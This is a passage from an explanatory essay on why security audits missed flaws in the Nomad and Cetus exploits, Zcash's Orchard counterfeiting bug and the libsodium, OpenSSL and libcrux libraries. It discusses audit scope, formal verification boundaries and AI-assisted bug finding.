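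A forged message could release someone else's money, so Nomad used a contract called Replica to check for forgeries. Genuine messages arrived in batches, and each batch had a root, a number calculated from all the messages in it. Before Replica acted on a message, someone had to prove mathematically that it belonged to a batch with a trusted root.

Halborn's *The Nomad Bridge Hack*, citing Nomad's post-mortem, traces the error to an upgrade on 21 June 2022. After the upgrade, Replica looked up each message in a table that matched proved messages to their roots, then checked whether the result was a trusted root. A message that nobody had proved had no entry, so the lookup returned zero. Nomad had entered zero as the first trusted root when it set up the contract, so Replica accepted messages that nobody had proved.

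According to BlockSec, trusting zero was safe in the old version of Replica because no real batch could have a root of zero. ITPro's *Nomad crypto bridge drained of $190 million through “chaotic” exploit* quotes the researcher samczsun as saying that zero is a common starting value but here had "a tiny side effect of auto-proving every message". The new check would have been safe with a different starting value.

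Thieves exploited the flaw on 1 August, 41 days after the upgrade. After one succeeded, others could copy the theft without understanding how it worked. Rekt's *Nomad Bridge* reports that the attack lasted two and a half hours and that Nomad first acknowledged it half an hour later. Some of the people who took money said they were rescuing it. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, puts the theft at $186 million and customers' losses after recoveries at about $100 million.

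### An audit of different code

The audit firm Quantstamp reviewed the bridge in June 2022, so its report was only weeks old in July. Tong, in *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack*, compared the code on the blockchain with the code Quantstamp had audited and found that only 18.6% of the live version of Replica's main file had been audited. The developers had substantially changed the functions for proving a message, deciding whether its root was acceptable and executing it. Tong works for Zellic, which sells audits, and was promoting a tool that makes such comparisons, but anyone could have made this one before the theft without special access.

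Quantstamp said that Nomad introduced the faulty code after the audit had begun. CyberScoop's *FTC settles with Illusory Systems in 2022 cryptocurrency hack* reports that, according to the FTC's complaint, the new code came after a security audit. Both accounts can be true if the developers wrote the code during the audit and released it afterwards.

This can easily happen, because developers don't usually stop work during an audit. Auditors know about the problem. In a report for another client, Quantstamp warns that the final version of the code may contain features that neither the audit nor the review of fixes covered. The client still has to notice which features those are and pay someone to review them.

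The FTC blamed the company, alleging that Nomad had advertised "security-first" services while releasing inadequately tested code, despite warnings about the dangers of poor testing. In December 2025 Nomad's operator, Illusory Systems, agreed to a settlement without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025). Particle News' *FTC Proposes Settlement With Nomad Operator After $186 Million Crypto Bridge Hack* reports that the company must still return about $37.5 million in recovered money.

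The proposed order also requires an independent assessment of the company's security programme every two years. The faulty upgrade was live for less than six weeks before the theft, so an assessment on that schedule would probably have come too late to find it. The assessments could still help if they made the company test each upgrade properly.

### Did the auditors warn Nomad?

After the theft, people noticed finding QSP-19 in Quantstamp's report. Rekt said it foreshadowed a similar vulnerability and quoted the auditors' comment on Nomad's response: "We believe the Nomad team has misunderstood the issue".

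QSP-19 concerned the step in which someone proves that a message belongs to a batch. The contract treats any unused places in a batch as zeros. Quantstamp pointed out that Replica would accept a proof for one of these empty places and record it as proved, even though it was not a message. Nomad answered that finding a message whose fingerprint matched an empty place was effectively impossible. Quantstamp replied that nobody needed to find one, because anyone could prove the empty place itself.

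Nomad seems to have been asking whether a thief could use the flaw, while Quantstamp was objecting to what the contract accepted. Both concerns are reasonable, but the auditors' comment shows that the two sides had still not agreed on what the finding meant when the report was finished. A client in that position can record a finding as answered while the auditor considers it open.

However, QSP-19 described a similar flaw, not the one the thieves exploited. In both, a contract treats zero as something proved. But the thieves skipped the proving step, so making that step reject empty places would not have stopped them. The theft also depended on code that, according to Quantstamp, did not exist when the audit began. The auditors' warning at Balancer was a much closer match, because they had reported the same error in a different pool.

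The finding could still have helped Nomad. Developers who understood it would have known that Replica had to handle zeros carefully, and might then have questioned a new check that looked up zero in a list of trusted roots.

### The overflow check at Cetus

Cetus is the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. As at Balancer, depositors receive shares of its token pools, and the program calculates how many tokens to charge for each share. On 22 May 2025 an attacker asked for a very large share and paid one unit of a token, the smallest amount possible.

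Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) traces the error to a check on the size of a number. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, and a result that needs more digits overflows. Suppose a calculator holds eight digits and multiplies a number by 100. Any number up to 999,999 is safe, but 1,000,003 times 100 is 100,000,300, which has nine digits. If the calculator drops the first digit, the answer becomes 300.

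A careful programmer would therefore make the program refuse any number above 999,999 before multiplying. Cetus had such a check, but its limit was too high. In the calculator example, it would have refused only numbers above 99,000,000. The real program had room for 256 binary digits and added 64 zeros to the end of a number, so it should have refused anything longer than 192 digits. Most numbers over that limit passed, lost their leading digits and came out far too small. The program then used the result to calculate the price of the attacker's share.

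Move, the programming language Cetus used, stops a program if an addition or multiplication produces too large a result. But it doesn't do this for the operation Cetus used here, which moves a number's digits to the left. The handwritten check was therefore the only protection. Dedaub remarks that most smart contract auditors know about this exception, so a reviewer who read the check closely would have had good reason to test its limit.

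### A correct finding and a faulty repair

Cetus first built its exchange for another blockchain, Aptos, and the audit firm OtterSec had already identified this danger when it reviewed that version in early 2023. The firm reported that the program did not check the size of the number before moving the digits, which could produce an incorrect result. It recommended a function called checked_shlw, which would detect the overflow, and Dedaub says this solved the problem.

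A couple of months later, the developers adapted the code for Sui. The original program used its own routines for 256-bit numbers because Aptos had no built-in support for them at the time. Sui did, and the Sui version of checked_shlw contained the wrong limit. OtterSec's advice had been right, but its review of the Aptos version couldn't show that the same protection would work on Sui.

The function's name may have made the error harder to notice. A reviewer who remembered the Aptos finding would have looked for checked_shlw, found it in the right place and perhaps moved on. This is a guess, but it would explain why a firm that had reported the missing check did not report the broken one.

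People on social media claimed that Cetus had ignored an earlier audit finding about a different limit, MAX_U64. Cetus said in its incident report that this finding was unrelated to the theft, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*.

### Who had agreed to read the library

OtterSec and MoveBit both reviewed the Sui version without finding the flaw. Move Maverick's *Low Findings*, a public list of audit results, dates MoveBit's report to April 2023. Zellic reviewed the exchange from 12 March to 8 April 2025. Lee and Hwang (2025) reported three informational findings and nothing more serious in *CetusProtocol*. The audit firm CertiK lists another review of 12 Cetus files, requested on 14 March and revised on 21 April, with no critical, major or medium findings.

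After the theft, Zellic said that the faulty function was in a library called integer-mate, which was outside the scope of its audit. Rekt's *Cetus* reports the statement and mocks it, comparing the audit to checking every window in a house and leaving the front door open. The exclusion clears Zellic's reviewers, but it meant that the audit did not cover the arithmetic that determined how much depositors paid. Trail of Bits' 2022 review of Balancer had similarly left out the pricing library.

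It is less clear whether the 2023 reviews covered the library. Dedaub suggests that the numerical code may have been out of scope, but Cetus said it had relied on audits of both its contracts and "the dependent open-source libraries" (quoted in Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security*). If Cetus is right, at least one reviewer had the faulty check in scope and missed it.

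Integer-mate was Cetus's own library, though Cetus called it an open-source library, which makes it sound like somebody else's work. Sui called it "a Cetus math library", and Peera's *Dissecting the Cetus Protocol Exploit on Sui* links to it in Cetus's code repository. Auditors often exclude libraries from outside suppliers, as ChainSecurity did for EulerSwap, partly because the supplier is responsible for them. Cetus had no outside supplier to rely on, so it needed to make sure that somebody reviewed the library.

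Cetus was also reassured that many other developers used the library. Rekt reports that the security firm Verichains found the same faulty function in the code of three other protocols. Kriya and FlowX repaired it after the theft, and Turbo Finance wasn't using it. Widespread use adds very little to a library's safety if the developers all copy it and wait for someone else to find its flaws.

Peera explains that the first repair corrected the limit but still let some edge cases through, so Cetus had to change the function again. In August 2025 an audit of another exchange, Momentum, found a different overflow error in integer-mate. Move Maverick lists that error as low severity.

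Cetus put the total taken at $223 million. It disabled the main pools within 30 minutes, too late to stop the theft. The validators, who run the computers that process Sui's transactions, then agreed to reject transactions from the attacker's addresses, which froze about $162 million. The attacker had already moved roughly $60 million to the Ethereum blockchain, out of the validators' reach. Critics objected that a blockchain whose operators could freeze funds was not really decentralised. Cetus asked Sui's validators and token holders to vote on returning the frozen money. The exchange reopened on 8 June, according to IQ.wiki's *Cetus Protocol*.

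### More time, wider scope or another review

The version of Nomad that Quantstamp agreed to audit did not contain the faulty combination, so more time would not have helped it find the flaw. Someone needed to review the upgrade, including its starting values, before it went live. CertiK's *Nomad Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* argues that a conventional audit would have struggled to find the flaw because auditors usually assume that developers will set up the contract correctly. CertiK has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a service that checks contracts after deployment, but OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* describes the same gap, noting that audits do not typically examine how outside services are configured at deployment.

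Tong's comparison would have directed a reviewer to the changed functions, but reading them might not have been enough. The code showed that Replica would accept as valid whatever root the developers supplied at the start. A reviewer would also have had to know or ask which root that would be, and it was zero. It would have been simpler to test the upgrade with its real settings by sending Replica a message that nobody had proved. Replica would have accepted it, making the flaw obvious.

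At Cetus, more time could have helped the 2023 reviewers if their scope included the library, since the faulty check was already there. Even then, a well-chosen test would have helped more than extra weeks. Dedaub advises developers to test overflow checks with numbers that overflow, and a number slightly over the correct limit would have exposed this fault. Extra time would not have helped Zellic find it, because its review excluded the library.

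Reviewing each deployment might not have saved Cetus either. Zellic noted that the contracts it reviewed were already running on Sui, but it did not review the library they used. The review needed to cover everything the live program relied on. Cetus's current bug bounty does cover dependencies, according to HackenProof's *Cetus Smart Contracts*.

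## Zcash, 2026: a missing constraint in a cryptographic library after four years in use

Zcash, a digital currency that can hide who pays whom, relied on a library with a flaw that would have let a dishonest user create counterfeit coins. The faulty code had been in use for four years, and at least one professional review before launch had covered the circuit that depended on it. A researcher hired to look for such flaws found it on 29 May 2026 with an AI model released the day before. The researcher seems to have found it before any thief did, unlike at Cetus, where a thief exploited the flaw in the mathematics library before anyone repaired it.

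### Proving a payment without showing it

Zcash's shielded payments hide the sender, the recipient and the amount, so the computers that run the network can't check a payment by looking at these details, as they could on most blockchains. Instead, the payer (the prover) sends the computers (the verifiers) a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data showing that the payment obeys the rules without revealing anything else about it.

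The rules take the form of a circuit, which here means a list of equations, called constraints, that the prover's hidden numbers must satisfy. The verifiers can confirm that the numbers satisfy every constraint without seeing the numbers themselves, but they can't enforce a rule that the designers left off the list.

A proof system is sound if a dishonest prover can't get a false statement past the verifiers. Suppose a taxpayer wants to prove that a tax payment is 20% of their income, without revealing the income. The first page of a hidden form gives the income that an employer has certified. The second page repeats the figure on several lines and calculates the tax from it. The constraints require all the lines on the second page to agree, and the tax to be 20% of the figure they show. But no constraint requires that figure to match the certified income, so a cheat could write a much smaller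 income on every line of the second page and the form would pass.

### The missing constraint

Zcash keeps shielded coins in pools, one for each generation of its privacy technology. Orchard, then the newest, opened on 31 May 2022. Users hold their money there as notes, each worth a certain amount. Spending a note reveals its nullifier, a number that works rather like a serial number. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) explains that each note must have exactly one nullifier, because the network catches double spending only by checking whether a nullifier has appeared before.

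The circuit therefore has to stop a payer from making up a second nullifier for the same note. It does so partly by checking that the payer used the right secret key, and this check includes an elliptic curve multiplication. The code for the multiplication came from halo2_gadgets, a library of ready-made circuit parts in Zcash's own repository. Other projects use the halo2 code too.

The multiplication starts from a value called the base, which comes from the address that owns the note. The prover supplies the base again for the main part of the calculation. According to the public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the constraints required the prover to use the same base at every step of that part but did not require it to be the one from the address. With a false base, a dishonest payer could make the wrong key pass the check, obtain a new nullifier and spend the same note again.

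The flaw also allowed theft, but only by someone who already knew the contents of the victim's note. For example, a thief who had broken into a user's wallet software could have taken coins even if the user kept the spending keys on a separate device.

The repair was small. The library's assign_advice function fills in a value, while copy_advice also constrains that value to equal one already in the circuit. The developers had used assign_advice for the base. The corrected code uses copy_advice at the first step, and an existing constraint forces the other steps to use the same base.

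### Why ordinary tests passed

Honest wallet software always copies the real base into the calculation. Its proofs were correct even without the missing constraint, so four years of ordinary payments gave no sign of a problem. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) calls this kind of gap "invisible on the happy path", meaning that it doesn't show when everyone uses the system as intended.

Fuzzing would not have helped much either, as QuillAudits' *Zcash Orchard Bug and Formal Verification* (2026) also argues. A fuzzer could have tried millions of amounts and addresses, and the software would have copied the base correctly every time. Fuzzing did find rounding errors at Balancer, because the ordinary program there gave slightly wrong answers to some inputs. A useful test for Zcash would have had a dishonest prover put a wrong base into the calculation, then checked that the verifiers rejected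 the proof. Somebody would have had to think to test this value that way, among all the hidden values in a large circuit.

Reviewers had a better chance of finding the flaw by reading the code, but it was not conspicuous. The code put the right base in place, but a reader had to remember the difference between two similar functions to see that a cheat could replace it. The same part of the calculation used a faster form of addition that fails in rare cases. It came with an argument that those cases can't arise in practice, which OSV's advisory accepts. The faster addition looks like the risky part of the code, and it may have drawn reviewers' attention away from the base.

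### Reviews before and after launch

Electric Coin Co. hired two firms to review the upgrade that introduced Orchard. One of them, NCC Group, began with the specification in March 2021 and turned to the code in June. Its review covered all of the main Orchard code "with the exception of the 'circuit' part". *Zcash NU5 Cryptography Review* (Alimi, Kircanski and Pornin, 2021) lists one medium and two low findings and no serious issue. The reviewers read the ordinary code for elliptic curve multiplication, which only computes the answer. The circuit's version, which was outside their scope, has the harder job of forcing a stranger to compute the answer honestly.

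QEDIT, the other firm, worked intermittently from 21 April to 24 September 2021. It had agreed to review the circuit that NCC Group left out. The overview of its review lists "the actual circuit implementation that describes the Orchard Action statement" as in scope. The Action statement is the set of claims about a payment that each Orchard proof is meant to establish, including the one that the circuit failed to enforce.

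QEDIT's overview does not name halo2_gadgets, so it is less certain that its review also covered the faulty component. If its reviewers read the multiplication code line by line, they missed the flaw. If they assumed that code was correct, they were reviewing a circuit whose soundness depended on code they had not checked, which would resemble the reviews of Cetus and Balancer that left out the mathematics library.

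Electric Coin Co.'s *NU5 security assessments complete* announced that "no serious or critical issues were found in either audit". This was true, and the company linked to both reports. But anyone who read only the announcement would have assumed that both firms had checked the circuit, when at most one had. Euler's users could have made the same mistake about its six audits.

Reviewers returned to some of this code for a January 2025 report by the audit firm Least Authority on OrchardZSA, a proposed extension of Orchard. In *ZCG OrchardZSA Protocol Final Audit Report*, Das and Richter give the scope as the proposed changes to the halo2 gadgets and the code that differed from the original. That is a sensible way to review an extension, but it assumes the original code is correct, presumably including the old multiplication.

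A machine-checked theorem about this multiplication existed before anyone found the flaw. By early May 2026, a developer had published six sets of proofs about the mathematics behind Orchard. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* (oxarbitrage) describes a result showing that the circuit's step-by-step method gives the same answer as ordinary multiplication. The method was correct, but the theorem did not rule out a dishonest prover applying it to the wrong base. Certora's proof at Balancer had a similar weakness.

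Before the disclosure, another developer had offered to formally verify the constraints. The Zcash forum post *Grant Application* requested $201,600 over 18 months to verify Orchard's circuit parts and the wider protocol, or $67,200 over four months for the circuit parts alone. The applicant pointed out that the firm Nethermind had used the same approach to find a severe soundness flaw in another project's circuit, and that Zcash's own parts "have not received this treatment yet".

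One forum member replied that the applicant's background was hard to assess because the applicant's published academic work was in medical mathematics, and asked how much of the protocol team's limited time the project would need. These were fair questions. A client who can't judge the work directly has to judge the person offering it, and may turn down a useful review as a result.

### A new model and a targeted search

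In April 2026 Shielded Labs, another organisation that supports Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to search for flaws continuously. Hornby could look again whenever better tools appeared, which an audit of one fixed version would not have allowed. The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby used the model for a "highly targeted review" of the Orchard circuit and found the flaw the next day. With the model's help, he then wrote a program that produced counterfeit coins on a private test network.

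Hornby already knew Zcash well, which makes it harder to describe the discovery as the work of a newcomer. NCC Group's 2021 report names him among its eight recipients, along with Jack Grigg, Daira Hopwood and Kris Nuttycombe, the engineers who confirmed his discovery in 2026. The report's second page lists the circuit as out of scope. QEDIT was reviewing the circuit at the time, so receiving the report doesn't mean that any of the four neglected it.

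Least Authority had meanwhile been searching the same code with slightly older models. Its *AI-Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* describes a seven-week project on five code repositories, including those for Orchard and halo2. The team spent two to three weeks collecting possible flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4, then three weeks checking them and writing reports. It confirmed 47 issues, six of them high severity, and rejected many duplicates and false alarms. The final reports went out on 29 May, the day Hornby found the flaw. One of the high-severity issues was in halo2. Least Authority's summary does not describe it, but BlockSec reports that earlier audits of the circuit with older models had missed the flaw Hornby found.

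The new model probably made some difference, but the two searches also used their models differently. Least Authority's agents began by looking through whole repositories, and later concentrated on particular kinds of attack and selected areas of the code. Hornby used his own instructions and software to direct the model at one circuit. QuillAudits reports that Opus 4.8 missed the flaw in three of four broader runs and found it when Hornby directed it to the right component. If so, the model could find the flaw, but not reliably without direction. A fair test of the models would give the older ones Hornby's instructions and the same component.

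Least Authority drew a similar lesson from its own project and suggested narrowing future searches to the most critical components and repeating them after major upgrades or new model releases. Repeating a search because new models are available treats an audit as out of date even if the code hasn't changed. Nomad's audit went out of date because the developers changed the code. Orchard's multiplication had the same flaw throughout, but by 2026 reviewers had tools that could find it, and attackers could expect to get similar tools.

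### The emergency repair

Shortly before midnight Mountain time on 29 May, Hornby reported the flaw to Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), whose engineers maintain much of the software. The engineers confirmed it within hours, according to Blockhead's *Zcash founder discloses critical Orchard forgery flaw fixed by emergency hard fork* (2026).

Correcting the circuit also changed the key that the network's computers use to check proofs, so everyone had to adopt the new version together. The developers first shut Orchard down with an emergency rule, which took effect on 2 June UTC and made the network reject all Orchard payments. The corrected circuit went live on 3 June, less than four days after Hornby's report. The Defiant's *Shielded Labs proposes new Zcash upgrade to prove ZEC supply* notes that other kinds of Zcash payment continued in the meantime.

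The price of Zcash's coin, ZEC, fell by more than 40% after the public disclosure on 4 June, even though nobody had shown that any coin was counterfeit.

### "Unlimited" counterfeiting and its limit

Wilcox and colleagues warned that the flaw could have let an attacker create "an unlimited amount of counterfeit ZEC within Orchard". According to the advisory, the overall ZEC supply could not have grown without limit. Both statements are correct, because the warning is only about coins inside the Orchard pool.

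A rule called the turnstile separates the two. Payments within Orchard are hidden, but the amounts that enter and leave the pool are public. The network keeps a running total and rejects any withdrawal that would take out more than users have put in. About 4.5 million ZEC, some 27% of the total supply, was in Orchard at the time, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Zcash (ZEC) Ecosystem Approves Ironwood Upgrade Consensus Rules* (2026). If a counterfeiter had created 10 million more, only about 4.5 million ZEC could have left the pool.

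The rule would have protected people who held ZEC elsewhere, but not the honest users of Orchard. It applies equally to real and counterfeit coins, so a counterfeiter who withdrew 4.5 million first would have left everyone else in the pool with coins they could not withdraw. BlockSec adds that someone could have withdrawn smaller amounts over a long period without reaching the limit. The shortage would have shown only when the remaining users tried to withdraw more than was left.

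There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the repair, but such evidence would be very hard to find. A nullifier from a double spend looks like any other, and the proof hides the values that would reveal it. The advisory reports that the turnstile confirmed the total supply was intact, but this means only that withdrawals from the pool had not exceeded deposits, so the pool could still have contained counterfeit coins. The turnstile also wouldn't have detected theft, since stolen coins are genuine. A victim might have noticed that they couldn't spend a note, but could easily have blamed a stolen key. The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded that there was no way to know whether anyone had used the flaw (Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*).

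Wilcox and colleagues consider earlier exploitation unlikely. They argue that the flaw had escaped some of the world's best cryptographers for years, that Hornby was unusually skilled and had the newest tools, and that the developers closed the gap within days of his report. It is reasonable to think that if few people could have found the flaw, few could have exploited it. But the argument relies on the same difficulty that let the flaw survive the audits, and an attacker who found it would have had good reason to keep quiet. The writers include Hornby and people from the organisation that hired him, and to their credit they tell users not to rely on their assessment.

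### A proof of the circuit, copied by hand

Within a week of the repair, another Zcash group, the Tachyon Foundation, had hired zkSecurity to look for similar flaws. In a one-week review starting on 8 June, two consultants examined the corrected Orchard and halo2 code and found nothing that affected the security of the live system. They left out parts of the library that Orchard does not use, as the client had directed. zkSecurity warns that one of these parts, for the standard routine SHA-256, is known to contain serious soundness problems, which matters to any other project that uses the library.

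Two of the four findings, both flagged by zkSecurity's AI scanner, were much like Hornby's. In each, the circuit did not fix a value that another developer might assume it fixed, but neither was dangerous in the way Orchard used the library.

The firm spent much of the week on a machine-checked proof that the whole Orchard circuit enforces what the Zcash specification requires. This is a much stronger result than the earlier theorem about multiplication, because it covers what a dishonest prover could get away with. A week would have been implausibly short for such a proof three years earlier, and developers told The Block that AI had cut this kind of work from years to weeks (The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026)).

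However, the proof covered a rewritten version of the circuit rather than the original source code. The consultants had rewritten it, with AI assistance, in a form their proof software could handle. zkSecurity states that the result "does not mechanically connect the ported circuits to their Rust source" (Rust is the original's programming language), so the consultants might have proved the soundness of a slightly different circuit.

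One of the firm's own findings shows how that can happen. The library contains a hashing routine, which condenses a message into a short value, and the routine is unsound if the message is empty. That should have made a general proof impossible, but the AI-written copy accepted only messages with at least one piece, so the proof succeeded. This did no harm in Orchard, which never hashes an empty message. But copying could hide a missing constraint in the same way. Someone copying the old multiplication might naturally have used the right base throughout, and then proved that the corrected copy was sound.

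zkSecurity also acknowledged that people had not reviewed all the specifications for the smaller parts. It still thought that its method would have exposed any flaw in the complete circuit "with very high probability", and it was working on a version that software could check against the real constraints. (The next section looks at other formally verified code in which the unproved parts mattered.)

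Shielded Labs continued its own search with Hornby, Anthropic and newer AI tools, and planned a formal verification project as well.

### Emptying the old pool

Even a perfect proof of the corrected circuit can't show what happened under the old one, so the developers decided to move everyone's coins to a new pool. On 28 July 2026 they activated an upgrade called Ironwood, which opened that pool with the repaired circuit and restricted Orchard to withdrawals, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). The Block describes the new pool as formally verified. But according to zkSecurity's report, dated two weeks earlier, work on connecting the proof to the source code was still under way, so it is unclear exactly which version of the circuit that description covers.

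Every coin that leaves Orchard now has to pass the turnstile. If users try to withdraw more than the pool received, that will show that someone counterfeited coins, and the excess will stay trapped in Orchard. About 11% of the Orchard balance had moved by the end of July, according to Galaxy's *Zcash Ironwood Upgrade*.

A commenter on the Zcash forum had objected that a fast counterfeiter could move fake coins before the owners of real ones moved theirs. The turnstile doesn't prevent this. It keeps the amount leaving Orchard from exceeding the amount that entered, so the total supply outside the pool stays correct, but the people who move last bear any loss. Some owners will also have lost their keys and will never move their coins, so counterfeits could leave in place of those coins without exceeding the limit, and nobody would be able to tell.

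## libsodium, OpenSSL and libcrux: flaws in audited and in formally verified cryptography

At Zcash, a developer had published a correct proof about the faulty multiplication, but it did not rule out the attack. Similar problems have occurred in libsodium, OpenSSL and libcrux, which have far more users. All three went through some kind of expert review, and people later found flaws in them. The libsodium flaw was in a function added after the library's 2017 audit. Of twelve flaws that OpenSSL announced in January 2026, only one was clearly in a component that an audit had covered. libcrux came with machine-checked proofs, and its developers and their main critic still disagree about what those proofs guaranteed.

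### libsodium: a function newer than the audit

One volunteer maintains libsodium, a free library that many companies and projects use. It went 13 years without an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The maintainer explains the flaw behind its first entry, CVE-2025-69277, in *A vulnerability in libsodium*, published on 30 December 2025.

Many of the library's calculations use points on an elliptic curve. They should use only points in the curve's main group, which the faulty function was meant to recognise. It multiplied a point by a fixed number that takes every point in the main group to the curve's zero point. On a clock face, the zero point would be at twelve. The function checked only that the result was horizontally centred, which is also true at six o'clock, so it accepted some points from outside the group. The corrected function also checks the result's vertical position.

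The maintainer noticed the mistake while adding a feature, because similar code in Zig, another programming language, gave different answers. The Zig code included the check that the maintainer had forgotten to add to libsodium.

Few programs were at risk, because the flaw mattered only to those that built custom cryptography on this curve and used the function to check points from untrusted sources. libsodium's ordinary signing functions don't use this function. NIST's *CVE-2025-69277 Detail* (2025) refers to "atypical use cases". NIST had not yet scored the flaw on the current version of the standard severity scale.

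Private Internet Access, a company that sells private internet connections, paid for the 2017 audit. The cryptographer Matthew Green carried it out, according to the company's *Libsodium Audit Results*. The company published the report, *Libsodium v1.0.12 and v1.0.13 Security Assessment* (2017), on 16 August. The audit covered those two versions and found nothing worse than low-severity issues. The auditors did not miss the flaw, because the faulty function did not yet exist. libsodium's changelog lists it as new in version 1.0.16, released that December.

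The auditors did notice a related problem and reported it in a footnote. A routine for converting keys did not check whether a point was on the curve at all. The next release added that check and also began rejecting points outside the main group. The changelog doesn't show whether the second check used the same incomplete test, but it was also added after the audit. The auditors had also tried to prove that some of libsodium's algorithms matched a formal specification, but ran out of time.

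### OpenSSL: twelve flaws and four partial audits

OpenSSL encrypts a large share of the world's internet traffic. It has had at least four published audits, all of them limited to certain parts of the library:

- NCC Group (2015) reviewed the development code for version 1.1.0. OpenSSL (2016) describes a first phase on components such as certificates and core arithmetic, and a second on TLS, the protocol behind secure websites.
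- Quarkslab's *OpenSSL Security Assessment* (2019) covers version 1.1.1. Two engineers spent 60 person-days on the newest form of TLS and three other components.
- 7ASecurity's *DEfO-2 OpenSSL HPKE PR Security Audit* (2023) covers one new encryption feature.
- Ammann, Dahlgren and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSSL Security Assessment*, report on nine engineer-weeks that Trail of Bits spent on version 3.1.2, mainly on a new internal architecture. They made 23 findings, none of high severity.

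OpenSSL is too large for anyone to read closely in nine engineer-weeks, which is about 360 working hours. White (2016), in *The OpenSSL 1.1 Audit*, put it at between 412,000 and 494,000 lines. To read all of it, even at its 2015 size, the Trail of Bits team would have had to cover more than 1,100 lines an hour. White's slide on the limits of the 2015 audit reads "Schedule, funding, or quality: Pick 2".

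On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL announced twelve new flaws. In *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, Mraz (2026) rates one high, one moderate and ten low, and credits all twelve to researchers at AISLE, a security company. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, AISLE says that its AI system found them, while people chose the targets and oversaw it. Another researcher independently reported the moderate flaw about a month after AISLE did. Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, and OpenSSL had inherited one of those from an older library, SSLeay.

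The clearest example in audited code is a low-severity flaw in BIO, OpenSSL's component for reading and writing data. A routine that collects text line by line could write past the end of its memory if it received a lot of text with no line breaks. The flaw affects versions as old as 1.0.2, so it was almost certainly in the code that NCC Group reviewed in 2015. White lists BIO in the scope but describes a focus on other functions, so the reviewers may have spent little time on this routine.

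It is harder to say whether an audit covered the high-severity flaw. OpenSSL copied a value from an incoming encrypted message into a fixed amount of memory without checking the value's length. An attacker could crash the program with an oversized value, and might be able to run code on the victim's computer. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.0* lists 3.0.0 as the first affected version, so the 2015 and 2018 reviews were too early to cover the flaw. Trail of Bits reviewed a later version, but the repair was in EVP, a general interface to the library's encryption routines (Tetlow 2026, *openssl*). Ammann and colleagues call it "unrealistic" to audit all of EVP by hand, and they read only the parts that touched the new architecture.

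The moderate flaw was in a feature added after OpenSSL 3.3, so it is newer than all four audits. Another flaw could leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted in the OCB encryption mode. Trail of Bits had listed the AES variants it reviewed, which did not include OCB, and warned that it had not reviewed the others. The flaw inherited from SSLeay affected signed messages in a format that secure email uses, and White's slides give secure email a lower priority.

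AISLE concludes that manual review "faces significant limits, even in mature, heavily audited codebases". The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells an AI alternative, but OpenSSL's maintainers decided which reports counted as vulnerabilities. The twelve flaws are good evidence that much of OpenSSL had gone unexamined, or had been examined badly, for a long time. They are weaker evidence of how often auditors miss flaws in code they actually read, since most were outside what the auditors had agreed or managed to cover. An AI system that can search the whole library is useful partly because it can leave less out.

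### libcrux: where the proofs stop

libcrux is a newer library from Cryspen, a company that specialises in formally verified software. (Its critics' recent writing calls it CE Labs.) Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes marketing that says libcrux "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance".

Only part of libcrux has proofs. Every verified system has a boundary between machine-checked code and code that people simply trust, which *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) calls the verification boundary. The libcrux developers write new algorithms in Rust, and a tool called hax translates them into F*, a language for writing proofs, where software checks the proofs. Older algorithms come from HACL*, a verified library that Firefox and Linux also use. Unverified code surrounds these algorithms, including the functions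 that other programmers call and the routines that use special processor instructions. Users also have to trust hax, the proof checker and the Rust compiler.

Kobeissi reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including the one that did the most visible damage. It caused decryption failures in the part of the messaging app Signal that keeps changing a conversation's encryption keys and has to withstand future quantum computers. The cause was endianness, the order in which a computer stores the bytes of a number. A library may have several versions of a routine for different processors, and if these use different byte orders, they can read the same bytes as different numbers. A proof about one version can't prevent this unless someone has also proved that the others match it.

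Another of the nine was in hpke-rs. Each message in a session needs its own number, and encrypting two messages with the same number can let an attacker forge or read messages. The library used a 32-bit counter, which silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and began repeating numbers. Few sessions will be that long, but this is the same kind of mistake as the overflow at Cetus. A proof about the encryption algorithm would not have caught it because the algorithm doesn't choose the numbers.

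### Wrong specifications and false assumptions

The other four errors were in the specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* explains three of them in detail, all in ML-KEM, a standard method designed to resist quantum computers and used for agreeing on a secret key.

ML-KEM compresses numbers before sending them and expands them on arrival. Both steps divide and then round to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder. To divide 17 by 10, it adds 5 to get 22, then divides by 10 and drops the remainder to get 2.

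Compression divides by 3,329, so the specification correctly adds 1,664, but expansion divides by a power of two. If the divisor is 16, for example, the specification should add 8. It adds 1,664 again, so it expands zero to 104 instead of zero.

Symbolic Software overstates the problem when it says that the specification disagrees with the official standard on every input for all five divisors that ML-KEM uses here. The claim is correct for four of them, but with the largest, 2,048, the specification and the standard give the same answer for more than two-thirds of inputs, including zero.

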